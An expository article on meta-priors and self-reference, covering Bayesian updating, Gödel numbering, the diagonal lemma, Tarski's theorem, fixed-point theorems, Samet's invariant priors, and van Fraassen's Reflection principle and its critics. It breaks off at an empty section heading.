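# Meta-priors and reflection: whether a bounded reasoner can represent its own foundations

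## Priors, formal systems and self-reference

In probability theory, a prior is the set of probabilities a reasoner starts from, before it sees a given body of evidence. A meta-prior is a probability distribution over the priors it might have started from. The study of meta-priors and reflection concerns reasoners that form beliefs about their own prior, rules of inference and reliability. Work on it comes from statistics, epistemology, mathematical logic and the theory of idealised learning agents. Much of this work concerns how far a reasoner with finite memory and time can represent its own foundations. Some of the answers are theorems, and understanding them requires a little of the mathematics of belief and of proof, as well as a method for building sentences that refer to themselves.

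### Priors and updating

Take a weighted coin. A reasoner knows that it lands heads either two times in three or one time in three, and considers the two cases equally likely. That even split is the reasoner's prior. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a hypothesis H once some evidence E is in:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose the first toss comes up heads. The overall chance of that was 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/2, so the probability that the coin favours heads is now (2/3 × 1/2) / (1/2) = 2/3. A second head would raise it to 4/5, and a tail after that would bring it back to 2/3. Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them.

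A second reasoner starts with a probability of 1/10 that the coin favours heads. After the same two heads, it reaches 4/13, or about 0.31. Both reasoners have applied Bayes' rule correctly, and their disagreement comes entirely from their starting probabilities. The rule updates those probabilities but does not supply them.

A Bayesian reasoner also needs a list of hypotheses. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes Bayesian reasoning as starting with a large collection of possible environments and ruling out those that conflict with what one observes. This suits a reasoner that is outside its world and has room to store every candidate, but the paper is about agents that live inside the world they reason about. Such an agent is smaller than its world, so it cannot hold even one complete and accurate model of it, and the world it has to model includes itself. The conditional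 probabilities it needs can also be undefined. The probability of B given A is P(A and B) / P(A), so if an agent already knows it will not do A, then P(A) = 0 and the probability of B given A is 0/0.

A bounded reasoner, one with finite memory and computing time, also does not know all the consequences of its beliefs. The rules of arithmetic determine whether a given thousand-digit number is prime, but someone who accepts those rules may still not know whether it is.

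### Formal theories and their codes

Logic is a cleaner setting for the same questions. A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference, stated explicitly enough that a program can check whether a sentence is an axiom and whether a step obeys a rule. A proof is a finite sequence of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. Because a program can check proofs, one with unlimited time could list every sentence provable in the theory. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, which has a few axioms about zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication, plus the principle of induction.

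A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. It is sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger property. Suppose a sound theory proves neither a sentence nor its negation. Adding the false one as an axiom gives a theory that is still consistent but proves a falsehood. Axioms play roughly the same role in a theory as the prior does for a Bayesian. Everything else is derived from them, and the rules of inference cannot establish whether they were a good starting point.

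Peano arithmetic has vocabulary only for numbers, not for sentences or proofs, so in 1931 Kurt Gödel published a method that gives every expression a number. Panu Raatikainen works through one such scheme in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering*. Each symbol gets its own number, such as 1 for "0", 2 for the mark ′ that means "the next number after", and 5 for "=". A string of symbols then becomes a list of numbers. The code for the whole string is the first prime raised to the first number on the list, times the second prime raised to the second number, and so on. The expression "0 = 0" gives the list 1, 5, 1, so its code is 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. Decoding works because every whole number above 1 breaks into primes in only one way. For example, 18 is 2¹ × 3², which gives the list 1, 2 and hence the expression 0′, the theory's name for the number one.

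The same method gives a code to a proof, which is a sequence of formulas, and to a computer program, which is a string of symbols. A program can then take another program's code, or its own, as input. The details of the scheme hardly matter, as long as a machine can convert symbols to codes and back.

Facts about expressions now correspond to facts about numbers. "The sentence with code y is the negation of the sentence with code x" is a cumbersome arithmetical relation between x and y. So is "x is the code of a proof, in the theory F, of the sentence with code y", which logicians abbreviate Prf(x, y). Raatikainen explains in the main entry, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, that if F is consistent and contains a modest amount of arithmetic, then for any number n and sentence A, F proves that n codes a proof of A if it does, and proves that n does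 not if it doesn't.

"A is provable" means that some such n exists. Write ⌜A⌝ for the code of A, and Prov(⌜A⌝) for "there is an x with Prf(x, ⌜A⌝)". Here the match is one-sided. Whenever F proves A, it also proves Prov(⌜A⌝), but when F does not prove A, it may be unable to prove that it doesn't. Checking one candidate proof takes finitely many steps, but there are infinitely many candidates to rule out.

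### The diagonal lemma and the liar

Coding gives a theory sentences about its own sentences. Getting a sentence about itself takes one more step, the diagonal lemma. Let A(x) be any formula with a single blank x, such as "x is even" or "x is the code of a provable sentence". Then there is a sentence D for which F proves

D ↔ A(⌜D⌝)

In words, D is true exactly when D's own code has the property A. The proof, which Raatikainen sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma*, uses only substitution. Putting a number into a formula is a mechanical operation, so arithmetic can express the corresponding operation on codes, and the number can be the formula's own code. Let B(x) be the formula "putting the number x into the formula with code x yields a sentence whose code has property A", and let k be the code of B(x). Then B(k) is true exactly when putting k into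 the formula with code k yields a sentence whose code has property A. The formula with code k is B(x), so that sentence is B(k) itself. Taking D to be B(k) proves the lemma.

People often describe D as a sentence that "says of itself" that it has property A. Raatikainen warns that this suggests too much, since the lemma shows only that D and the statement that D has property A provably have the same truth value, not that they have the same meaning. The same truth value is enough for the theorems relevant here.

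The most famous self-referential sentence is the liar, a sentence L that reads "L is not true". If L is true, then L is not true, which is a contradiction, so L is not true. But "L is not true" is L itself, so L is true after all. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* points out, this version of the reasoning never assumes that every sentence is either true or not, so giving up that assumption does not block it. In a formal theory, the paradox cannot be blamed on loose grammar, as it might be in everyday language, because the diagonal lemma builds the sentence out of ordinary arithmetic.

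Suppose a consistent theory F had a truth predicate, meaning a formula True(x) for which F proved True(⌜A⌝) ↔ A for every sentence A. The diagonal lemma, applied to the formula "not True(x)", gives a sentence L for which F proves L ↔ not True(⌜L⌝). By assumption F also proves True(⌜L⌝) ↔ L. F therefore proves that L is equivalent to its own negation, so F is inconsistent, contrary to assumption. So F has no such formula. This is Alfred Tarski's theorem that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot define truth for its own language. A stronger theory can define truth for a weaker one, but that definition is outside the weaker theory.

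The contradiction disappears when "provable in F" replaces "true". The lemma then gives a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability in F, which F cannot prove if it is consistent. Provability in F is definable within arithmetic but truth is not, so the two cannot coincide. Gödel noticed that truth is undefinable before the result became associated with Tarski. According to Raatikainen, he discovered this in 1930 while trying to prove the consistency of a stronger theory by arithmetical means, and that attempt led to the incompleteness theorems.

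### Operators and fixed points

An operator is a rule that takes an object of some kind and returns an object of the same kind: a theory for a theory, or a probability for a probability. A fixed point of an operator is an input that comes back unchanged. Updating on a single head is an operator on the coin reasoner's probability. If p is the probability that the coin favours heads, a head turns it into 2p / (1 + p), and this equals p only when p is 0 or 1. Those two values are the two certainties, and no run of tosses will shift a reasoner who holds either. (Logicians also call D a fixed point of the formula A. They mean it a little more loosely, because D and A(⌜D⌝) are different sentences that F proves equivalent.)

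The liar paradox can be seen as the lack of a fixed point. The liar sentence L is equivalent to its own negation, so its truth value would have to stay the same when true and false are swapped, and neither value does. If truth values can be any number from 0 to 1, the swap becomes p → 1 − p, which has a fixed point at 1/2.

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem generalizes this. Every continuous function from a closed ball to itself has at least one fixed point. The same holds for any non-empty, closed, bounded and convex set in a finite-dimensional space, where convex means that the set contains the line segment between any two of its points. The probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes form such a set, so the theorem applies to beliefs.

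Brouwer's theorem does require continuity. For example, the function on the interval from 0 to 1 that returns 1 for every input below 0.3 and 0 otherwise has no fixed point. A sentence about its own probability can produce exactly this sort of jump. Kakutani's theorem covers such cases by letting a rule return a set of values. Suppose a rule assigns to each point of a set like those in Brouwer's theorem a non-empty convex subset of that set, and the rule's graph is closed, meaning that it contains all limits of its points. Then some point belongs to its own subset. In the example, assigning 0.3 the entire interval from 0 to 1 fills in the jump. The conditions then hold, and 0.3 belongs to its own subset.

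Neither theorem guarantees a unique fixed point or gives a quick way to find one. This is a serious gap for a bounded reasoner that needs one.

### Four senses of representing one's foundations

"Representing one's own foundations" can mean at least four things, and a reasoner could do some of them without the others.

Representing one's own foundations can mean describing one's rules. Peano arithmetic does this with the formula Prf(x, y), which captures exactly what counts as a proof in the system. The coin reasoner's description would state Bayes' rule, the two hypotheses and their starting probabilities of 1/2.

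A bounded reasoner can have a full description of its own rules without knowing its current beliefs, because it may not have worked out what the rules yield. Suppose the coin reasoner, having seen one head, gives probability 2/3 to the coin's favouring heads. The reasoner is introspective if it is also certain that 2/3 is the probability it gives, and a description of its rules does not guarantee that certainty. The one-sidedness of provability is the same gap in logic, because a theory can describe its proof relation perfectly and still be unable to identify all the sentences it fails to prove. Abram Demski's essay *Reflective Bayesianism* applies the point to an idealised decision procedure, which may act differently from how it expects to act unless it knows every logical consequence of its own definition.

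A reasoner might know its rules and its beliefs and still wonder whether the rules lead to the truth. Being certain that they do is certainty of one's own soundness. For a theory F this would be the claim that everything F proves is true, and Tarski's theorem rules out the obvious way of putting it, because F has no predicate for "true". The usual substitute is an infinite list of statements, one for each sentence A:

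Prov(⌜A⌝) → A

Logicians call statements of this form reflection principles. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem and Löb's theorem severely limit which of them F can prove about itself.

Finally, justifying one's prior means having a good reason to start from these probabilities and no others. *Reflective Bayesianism* distinguishes the system a person reasons with from the system they endorse. People who work in set theory believe it is consistent and would stop using it if they seriously doubted this. But set theory cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, so their confidence in it has to come from somewhere else.

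Demski's example of how a Bayesian can go wrong is the coin from earlier, except that the coin is now fair. The odds depend only on the number of heads minus the number of tails, and with a fair coin that difference wanders without limit in both directions. So the reasoner grows confident that the coin favours heads, later becomes just as confident that it favours tails, and keeps switching for ever. It applies Bayes' rule correctly at every toss, and may know its rules and current probabilities exactly, but it goes wrong because its prior gives no probability to the coin being fair.

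### Two terms without a standard definition

Neither "meta-prior" nor "reflection operator" has one agreed meaning. In *Meta-Thompson Sampling* (2021), a paper on learning which of several options gives the highest reward, Kveton, Konobeev and colleagues use "meta-prior" for a prior over priors and note that Bayesian statisticians would call it a hyper-prior. In *Predictive-Coding-Based Autonomous Regulation of Internally Generated and Externally Coupled Processing* (2026), a paper on human-robot interaction, the meta-prior is a number that controls how strongly a neural network's learned expectations constrain its interpretation of new sensory data. *Recent Advances in Autoencoder-Based Representation Learning* (2018) follows Yoshua Bengio and colleagues in using "meta-priors" for very general assumptions about the world, such as the assumption that data tend to fall into clusters.

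In what follows, a meta-prior is a probability distribution over the priors a reasoner might have or might have had. For example, someone who thinks the coin reasoner is equally likely to have started from 1/2 or 1/10 has a meta-prior. Statisticians use the related term "hyperprior" for a distribution over the parameters of a prior.

The term "reflection operator" comes from logic, where it has more than one meaning. In *Conservativity spectra and generalized Ignatiev model* (2022), reflection operators map a theory S to a reflection principle for S, restricted to formulas of a chosen complexity. Suzuki (2026), in *Dependent choice and iterated beta_n-model reflection*, defines a "generalized reflection operator" as any map on formulas that keeps a formula's variables and respects substitution for them. Suzuki's main example maps a statement to the claim that every set belongs to some suitable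 model in which the statement holds.

Here the term means a map from a prior or a theory to a new one, built from what the first contains or implies about the system's own beliefs or proofs. For theories, a simple example is the map that adds every sentence of the form Prov(⌜A⌝) → A to F. The right map for priors is much less obvious.

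## Priors over priors and the reflection operator

A reasoner might be unsure which of two priors to use for a series of coin tosses. Both treat the tosses as independent, but one gives heads a probability of 0.9 on every toss and the other gives it 0.1. If the reasoner gives each prior a probability of one half, that assignment is a meta-prior. A statistician would also call it a hyperprior, because the two priors differ only in one parameter, the probability of heads.

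For a bet on the first toss, the reasoner averages the two priors and gets 1/2 × 0.9 + 1/2 × 0.1 = 0.5. Someone certain that the coin is fair would accept the same odds. If the toss comes up heads, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the heads-heavy prior from 0.5 to 0.9, so the probability of heads on the next toss becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The person certain that the coin is fair would stay at 0.5 even after a hundred heads in a row.

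### What a meta-prior adds

The two reasoners differed before the first toss, but revealing the difference takes a bet on two tosses rather than one.

| First two tosses | Even split between 0.9 and 0.1 | Certain of a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| heads, tails | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| tails, heads | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| tails, tails | 0.41 | 0.25 |

A third reasoner could start from the probabilities in the middle column without considering priors over priors. After one head, it would give the next head a probability of 0.41 / 0.5 = 0.82, just as the first reasoner does. Averaging turns any meta-prior into an ordinary prior. The average for a single toss is only 0.5, but the average for a sequence also preserves the dependence between tosses, which lets the reasoner learn from them.

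Some researchers concluded that higher-order probabilities are redundant. Henry Kyburg's *Higher Order Probabilities* (2013) finds no conceptual or computational advantage in them, whether every level consists of degrees of belief or the lower level consists of frequencies. Judea Pearl's *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (2013) goes further, arguing that the model that yields a probability already contains the information about how accurate that probability is. The coin example supports this, since the middle column determines both the 0.5 and how far it will move after a toss. (Both papers date from the 1980s and went online in 2013.)

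Hyperpriors are still convenient. Suppose a mint makes many coins, and the probability of heads varies from coin to coin. A statistician might describe this variation with a beta distribution, a curve on the interval from 0 to 1 with two adjustable parameters, and put a hyperprior over those parameters. Tosses of one coin then help predict tosses of the next, because they are evidence about the mint. The average over the hyperprior is an ordinary prior over all the tosses of all the coins, but few people could write it down directly. Averaging can also produce a shape that no single beta distribution has, much as the average of two bell curves with distant centres has two peaks.

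### Dropping a prior

So far the reasoner has averaged its priors. In a model that the economist Pietro Ortoleva published in 2012, the agent instead acts only on its most probable prior. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, summarizes how the agent responds to an event. If its chosen prior gave the event at least some small probability ε, the agent conditions on the event as usual. Otherwise, it drops that prior, updates its second-order belief, and adopts whichever prior is now the most probable.

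For example, let the agent give probability 0.9 to a fair-coin prior and 0.1 to a biased prior on which heads has probability 0.9, with ε set to 1%. A run of six heads has a probability of 1/64, or about 1.6%, under the fair-coin prior, so the agent keeps that prior. An averaging reasoner would already give the biased prior a probability of 0.79. A run of seven heads has a probability of only 0.8% under the fair-coin prior, so the agent drops it, and the updated second-order belief puts 0.87 on the biased prior. The agent drops the fair-coin prior only if it hears of the run as one event. If it applied the test toss by toss, each head would have a probability of 1/2 under the fair-coin prior, and the prior would never fail.

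Schipper's agent reconsiders its prior when it becomes aware of a possibility it had never conceived of, which need not involve observing anything. The old prior gave that possibility no probability, not even zero. Reverse Bayesianism, the standard proposal for such cases, lets the agent spread its probabilities over the new, finer possibilities in many ways, as long as the old possibilities keep their relative likelihoods. If p was twice as likely as not-p, it stays twice as likely once the agent has also thought of q.

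Schipper shows that even a little doubt about the prior can upset this. Suppose an agent gives probability 0.9 to a prior on which p has probability 1/2, and 0.1 to another on which p has probability 2/3. It acts on the first because that prior is more probable. Then it becomes aware of q. The first prior has many acceptable refinements, which differ in how they divide p and not-p between q and not-q. Suppose the agent takes ten of them seriously and gives each 0.09, but considers only one refinement of the second prior, which keeps the whole 0.1. That refinement is now the most probable candidate, so the agent acts on it. An outsider sees the probability of p jump from 1/2 to 2/3, although the agent has learned nothing about p. The same construction works however small the initial doubt is, provided the favoured prior splits into enough refinements.

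Schipper reads the result both as a criticism of reverse Bayesianism and as a generalization of it, suited to experiences that change a person's whole outlook. But the result depends heavily on picking one prior. The ten refinements still have a combined weight of 0.9, so an agent that averaged over its priors would give p a probability of 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 2/3, or about 0.517, both before and after it thought of q. Under the picking rule, the agent's behaviour depends on how finely it divides its second-order belief, which seems a poor reason to change its mind about p.

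### Doubts about doubts

A meta-prior is a set of probabilities, and a reasoner may be unsure of those too. A distribution over meta-priors could express this uncertainty, but the reasoner may then doubt that distribution as well. In *Fading Foundations*, Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017) quote the statistician Leonard Savage, who thought that anyone who allows second-order probabilities will be unable to stop the series. Savage took this as a reason to do without them.

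Hume raised the same worry much earlier, in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature*. He argued that because human faculties are fallible, every piece of reasoning needs a second judgement about how often such reasoning has gone wrong. The second judgement is also fallible, so it needs a third. Hume thought each round weakens the original belief, "till at last there remain nothing of the original probability". David Owen's *Scepticism with regard to Reason* describes how badly later philosophers received this argument. David Stove called it "one of the worst arguments ever to impose itself on a man of genius". Thomas Reid was also a severe critic, but he accepted Hume's conclusion that reason cannot defend reason.

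Peijnenburg and Atkinson (2011), in *An Endless Hierarchy of Probabilities*, discuss the argument as an objection to radical probabilism, the view that every factual claim is merely probable. Their main example comes from Nicholas Rescher. A proposition q has probability 0.9, the statement that it does also has probability only 0.9, and so on without end. Rescher concluded that we would know effectively nothing about q. By Hume's reckoning, q's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.81 to 0.729 and eventually shrinks to zero.

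Atkinson and Peijnenburg answer that this multiplication leaves out half of the calculation. Let A₁ be the statement that q has probability 0.9. If A₁ is false, q may still be true, so the full formula is

P(q) = P(q | A₁) × P(A₁) + P(q | not A₁) × P(not A₁).

Rescher's example does not specify the probability of q when A₁ is false. Atkinson and Peijnenburg choose 0.3 for the sake of argument, and use the same two numbers, 0.9 and 0.3, at every level. A statement whose support has probability x then has probability 0.9x + 0.3(1 − x), or 0.3 + 0.6x. If the doubts stop at A₁, then A₁ has probability 0.9 and q has probability 0.84. One more level of doubt lowers the probability of A₁ to 0.84 and that of q to 0.804, and a further level lowers the probability of q to 0.7824. As levels are added, the probability of q converges to 3/4, the fixed point of the map from x to 0.3 + 0.6x.

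Each level multiplies the remaining distance from 3/4 by 0.6, so the remote levels hardly matter. If the reasoner knows nothing about the probability of the tenth statement in the series, so that it could be anywhere from 0 to 1, the probability of q varies by only about 0.006. Atkinson and Peijnenburg call this fading foundations. A bounded reasoner can stop after a few levels and know roughly how large its error is.

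The reply works only if the probability of q given that A₁ is false is above zero and below the probability of q given A₁. If it is zero at every level, and the other number stays at 0.9, the probability does decline as Hume said. The series can also fail to converge to a value independent of its far end if the statements come to imply each other almost perfectly, and quickly enough, as the series goes on. The endless series must also be consistent, and *A Consistent Set of Infinite-Order Probabilities* (Atkinson and Peijnenburg, 2013) shows that it is by describing a model. With the numbers above, a coin comes from one of two machines, one of which makes coins that land heads with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.3. The toss of another trick coin decides which machine to use, that coin comes from one of two further machines, and so on.

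The source of the conditional probabilities remains an open question. In the endless series, the final value comes entirely from these numbers, such as 0.9 and 0.3, and a reasoner can doubt them too. Atkinson and Peijnenburg accept this and argue that such doubts turn the single chain into a branching network, where the influence of distant parts also fades. Their argument rebuts the claim that endless doubt must leave q with probability zero or no probability, but it does not supply the conditional probabilities at any level. Hume instead observes, later in *Of Scepticism With Regard To Reason*, that nobody actually loses all belief through repeated doubt, and infers that belief is more a matter of feeling than of thought.

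### A prior that averages its own beliefs

Game theorists face the same endless series when they model players' beliefs about each other's beliefs. They usually replace the series with a single structure, due to John Harsanyi, in which each player has a set of possible "types". *Complete Conditional Type Structures (Extended Abstract)* (2023) explains that each type comes with probabilities for the unknown facts and for the other players' types, which are enough to generate the entire infinite hierarchy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models of Higher-Order Probability* describes a similar construction for a single reasoner, in which each possible world has a probability function.

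Samet (1996), in *Looking Backwards, Looking Inwards*, studies the relation between priors and self-knowledge using a set of states and a belief function. The function assigns to each state w a distribution t(w) over states, which represents the agent's beliefs in w. Because the agent's beliefs are themselves facts about each state, t(w) also covers what the agent believes about its own beliefs.

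Now take a prior m over the states. It gives a probability to each belief the agent might hold, namely the total probability of the states in which the agent holds it. Averaging the beliefs with these weights produces a new prior:

R(m)(E) = ∫ t(w)(E) dm(w)

With finitely many states, the integral is a sum over states of each state's probability times the probability that the agent would give E in that state. In the coin example, the weights on the two priors came from a separate distribution, but here they come from m itself, through what it implies about the agent's beliefs. This makes R a reflection operator, though Samet does not use that term. He calls a prior that satisfies R(m) = m an invariant prior, and notes that it is the same as an invariant distribution of a Markov chain, a process that jumps at random between states with probabilities that depend only on the present state. Applying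 R once corresponds to one jump.

Samet's example has two states. In state 1 the agent gives the states probabilities t(1) = (1/3, 2/3), and in state 2 it gives them t(2) = (2/3, 1/3). It always leans towards the wrong one. Start from the prior (1, 0), which is certain of state 1. Applying R gives t(1), or (1/3, 2/3). The next application gives state 1 a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 2/3 = 5/9. Continuing in this way gives

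(1, 0) → (1/3, 2/3) → (5/9, 4/9) → (13/27, 14/27) → … → (1/2, 1/2).

If p is the probability of state 1, R replaces it with 2/3 − p/3. Each step flips the sign of p − 1/2 and divides its size by 3, so the sequence converges to (1/2, 1/2), the only invariant prior in the example.

The steps also describe the agent's hierarchy of beliefs. If the agent is in state 1, it gives state 1 a probability of 1/3. It therefore thinks there is a 1/3 chance that it gives state 1 a probability of 1/3, and a 2/3 chance that it is in state 2 and gives state 1 a probability of 2/3. The average, 5/9, is the probability it expects itself to give state 1. Its expectation of that expectation is 13/27. If the agent knew its own beliefs, both expectations would be 1/3.

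With finitely many states, R always has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem, because it is a continuous map from the set of priors to itself. Applying R repeatedly may not converge to one. If the agent were certain of state 2 in state 1, and certain of state 1 in state 2, the prior (1, 0) would alternate with (0, 1) forever, although (1/2, 1/2) is again invariant. R can also have more than one fixed point. If the agent always knew which state it was in, R would return every prior unchanged, so invariance would not constrain the prior.

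### Samet's theorem

A Bayesian's current beliefs should be its earlier beliefs conditioned on what it has learned since. Samet removes the reference to evidence. Because evidence that changes an agent's beliefs leaves it holding the new ones, those beliefs should equal the prior conditioned on the fact that the agent holds them. Samet imagines asking John how likely he thinks President Clinton's re-election is today, given that tomorrow he will think it at least 0.6 likely. A Bayesian has to answer "at least 0.6".

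With finitely many states, this condition has a simple form. Let T(b) be the set of states in which the agent's belief is b. A prior m is Bayesian for the agent if

m(E | T(b)) = b(E)

for every event E and every belief b that has a positive probability under m. Samet's theorem is that a prior is Bayesian exactly when it is invariant and gives probability 1 to the agent's being introspective, that is, certain of its own current beliefs. The finite case shows why.

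Suppose m is Bayesian. The probability of E is the sum, over all beliefs b, of m(T(b)) × m(E | T(b)). Because m is Bayesian, the second factor is b(E), so the sum is the average of the agent's beliefs in E, which is R(m)(E). So m is invariant. To prove introspection, let E be T(b). The Bayesian condition gives b(T(b)) = m(T(b) | T(b)) = 1, so an agent with belief b is certain that its belief is b. Samet's proof for infinite spaces is similar, but it divides the probabilities into narrow intervals and bounds the error.

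For the other direction, suppose that m is invariant and that the agent is introspective in every state with positive probability. By invariance, the prior probability that E is true and the agent's belief is b equals the average probability that the agent gives this combined event. In T(b), the agent is certain that its belief is b, so it gives the combined event probability b(E). In the other states, it is certain that its belief is something else, so it gives the combined event probability zero. The average is therefore m(T(b)) × b(E), and dividing by m(T(b)) gives the Bayesian condition.

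The two-state example shows that invariance alone is too weak. The prior (1/2, 1/2) is the correct average of the agent's beliefs, but someone who started from it and learned that the agent's belief was (1/3, 2/3) would know that the state was 1, even though that belief gives state 1 a probability of only 1/3. The agent's beliefs carry information that the agent does not use, because it does not know which beliefs it has.

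Such failures can be quite ordinary. Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, discusses an example from the literature on evidence, a clock face without marks that can be read only to within a minute. At n minutes past the hour, the evidence leaves n − 1, n and n + 1 open. Suppose the viewer gives each a probability of 1/3. The viewer would have a different belief at each of these three times, and so is also unsure which belief they have now. A prior that treats all sixty minutes alike is invariant, by symmetry. But it is not Bayesian, because the viewer has a belief centred on n only at minute n, so anyone who knew exactly what the viewer believed could work out the exact time.

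Samet's theorem derives introspection from being Bayesian, without assuming it. Introspection is demanding for a bounded reasoner, which may not have worked out what it believes. Sentences that refer to their own probability cause further trouble. If an agent is introspective in every state, the operator becomes much simpler. R leaves each of the agent's possible beliefs unchanged, so it also leaves their averages unchanged, including R(m). One application therefore reaches a fixed point, with R(R(m)) = R(m) for every prior m.

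### The observer and the observer's prior

So far the prior m has been outside the model. The agent's beliefs vary from state to state, so the agent can be uncertain about them, but m is the same in every state and no one in the model has beliefs about it. Samet brings the prior into the model by adding another agent, the observer, whose belief in each state serves as the prior. "The agent has a Bayesian prior" is then true in some states and false in others, and has a probability like any other event. By Samet's theorem, which carries over to this setting, the observer's belief is a Bayesian prior for an agent exactly in those states where it is invariant for that agent and the observer is certain that the agent is introspective.

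Samet leaves open who the observer is. It may be the same agent at an earlier time, a real onlooker, or a mathematical object described as a believer. One observer may also correspond to several agents. If the observer's belief is an invariant prior for all of them and the observer is certain of some event, then the observer is certain that all the agents are certain of it, that they are all certain of that, and so on. This is because the observer's probability of 1 is the average of an agent's probabilities, none of which can exceed 1, so they must all equal 1 except in cases to which the observer assigns probability 0.

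The observer's own belief now varies from state to state, so one can ask what prior it came from. An introspective observer is certain of having exactly its present belief, which makes that belief an invariant prior for the observer. But using the present belief as the prior only describes a reasoner that has learned nothing since a moment ago. An earlier prior, from which evidence has since moved the observer, needs its own belief function, and thus a further observer. Samet mentions the possibility of "observers for the observers" as a way to model several periods. Beliefs about the process that produced a prior, which the economist Robin Hanson calls pre-priors, would have to belong to such an additional observer. In any finite model, at least one observer will have beliefs whose prior the model does not represent, unless some observer serves as its own prior or the observers form a cycle.

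### Trusting one's later beliefs

If the observer is a person today and the agent is the same person tomorrow, Samet's Bayesian condition closely resembles a principle that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984 under the name Reflection. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, states it as follows. Let Cr₀ be someone's credences, or degrees of belief, now, and Cr₁ their credences at a later time. Then for any proposition A and number r,

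Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r.

The person treats their later self as an expert, so their credence in A today equals the average of the credences they might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely they think each one is. The reasoner with the two coin priors meets this condition before the first toss. It expects its probability for heads on the second toss to become either 0.82 or 0.18, with equal chances, which average to its present 0.5.

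*A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (Spohn 2023) restricts A to "worldly" propositions, which exclude propositions about one's own beliefs. Samet's events include such propositions, which is how his condition forces introspection.

The number r must be fixed. In 1966 David Miller appeared to derive an absurdity from a principle of the same form by substituting "the probability of not-A" for r. The condition then becomes that A and not-A are equally probable, and a few more steps lead to the conclusion that every proposition has probability 1/2. Atkinson and Peijnenburg endorse Brian Skyrms's diagnosis that the substituted phrase refers to different numbers in different circumstances, whereas the principle holds for one number at a time.

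Van Fraassen's argument for Reflection uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that a person considers fair given their own credences but that together guarantee a loss. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that tonight they will be 99% confident they can fly. Their credence today that they can fly, conditional on becoming that confident, is 1%. Today they will therefore sell for one cent a ticket that pays a dollar if they can fly, with the sale cancelled if they don't become that confident. If they do, they will buy the ticket back tonight for 99 cents and lose 98 cents, whether or not they can fly. If they also bet 49 cents at even odds that they will become that confident, they lose 49 cents in either case.

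The flying example comes from David Christensen, who meant it as a counterexample to Reflection. A person is certain that they will take a drug, LSQ, which makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Reflection requires them to be 99% confident of this now, which is absurd, because taking the drug is no evidence of being able to fly. William Talbott's example relies on ordinary forgetting. Someone eating spaghetti for dinner knows that they will eventually forget the meal and remember only that they have spaghetti one night in ten. Reflection requires them to assign a probability of 0.1 to having spaghetti tonight, even as they eat it. Briggs adds a student who is undecided about God and expects to become a believer at a university where all the professors think that people may choose their beliefs. Enrolling there is hardly evidence that God exists.

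One response is to reject the Dutch book argument. Christensen compares a person's credences at two times to those of two different people, who can disagree without either being irrational, even though a bookmaker could profit from the disagreement. Briggs objects that inference and planning require more agreement between a person's earlier and later selves than there is between strangers. Spohn reports that van Fraassen later defended the principle by claiming that one's epistemic self ceases to exist in the problem cases, so the principle doesn't apply to them. Spohn calls this a "strange recourse", and the claim does seem too strong for a case as ordinary as forgetting a dinner.

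Most philosophers have instead restricted the principle. Ned Hall requires the person to expect to get true evidence and respond to it rationally, Simon Evnine requires them to know that their beliefs will improve, and Adam Elga requires them to trust both their future memory and their future judgement. In Briggs's exact version, Qualified Reflection, the principle holds if the person is certain that they will update by conditioning and that whatever they come to accept as evidence will be true. Qualified Reflection follows from the axioms of probability, given some idealizing assumptions. One is that the person has perfect introspection about their present credences. Another is that the possible pieces of evidence exclude each other and cover every case, which rules out the unmarked clock.

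Hardly anyone is certain of never forgetting and never being fooled, so Qualified Reflection rarely applies. For everyone else Briggs offers Distorted Reflection:

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r − D(r)

Here D(r) is the amount by which the person expects a later credence of r to exceed what the evidence will warrant. In Patrick Maher's example, Persi is a persuasive magician who can convince anyone that he knows how a fair coin landed. A listener thinks it 90% likely that he knows and 10% likely that he is guessing. If Persi announces heads, the listener will become certain of heads, although the announcement warrants a credence of only 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95. So D(1) is 0.05, and the listener's credence in heads today, given certainty of it tomorrow, should be 0.95. In the simplest version of the LSQ case, the correction cancels the drug's effect, and the person's credence in being able to fly does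 not change.

Distorted Reflection holds for any coherent credences, since D(r) is defined as r minus the left-hand side. Briggs compares it to Bayes' theorem, which also only expresses a probability that is hard to compute in terms of easier ones. The estimate of how far one's future judgement will go astray has to come from elsewhere. Briggs argues that the Dutch book exposes "self-doubt", not incoherence. Unlike someone who believes both A and not-A, someone who merely believes that they have contradictory beliefs can be coherent. They must be wrong about something, but everything they believe could be part of one consistent description of the world. Someone who expects to take LSQ is in a similar position, and may have good evidence for doubting their future judgement.

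Spohn handles the excluded cases by reversing the principle. Someone's earlier credences should defer to their later ones when they expect to learn, but their later credences should defer to their earlier ones, whatever those were, when they have forgotten something or had too much to drink. Someone who no longer remembers dinner but finds out that they were once certain it was spaghetti should become certain again. Spohn's full reflection principle combines both directions by requiring deference to the superior of two states of belief. The person concerned judges which state is superior, and Spohn deliberately keeps that judgement outside the probability model to avoid having to ask how probable it is that one state is superior to another. As with Samet's last observer, the model relies on the judgement but does not include beliefs about it. The principle also covers only one change of belief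 at a time and leaves longer series of changes unsolved.

### Changes that conditioning could explain

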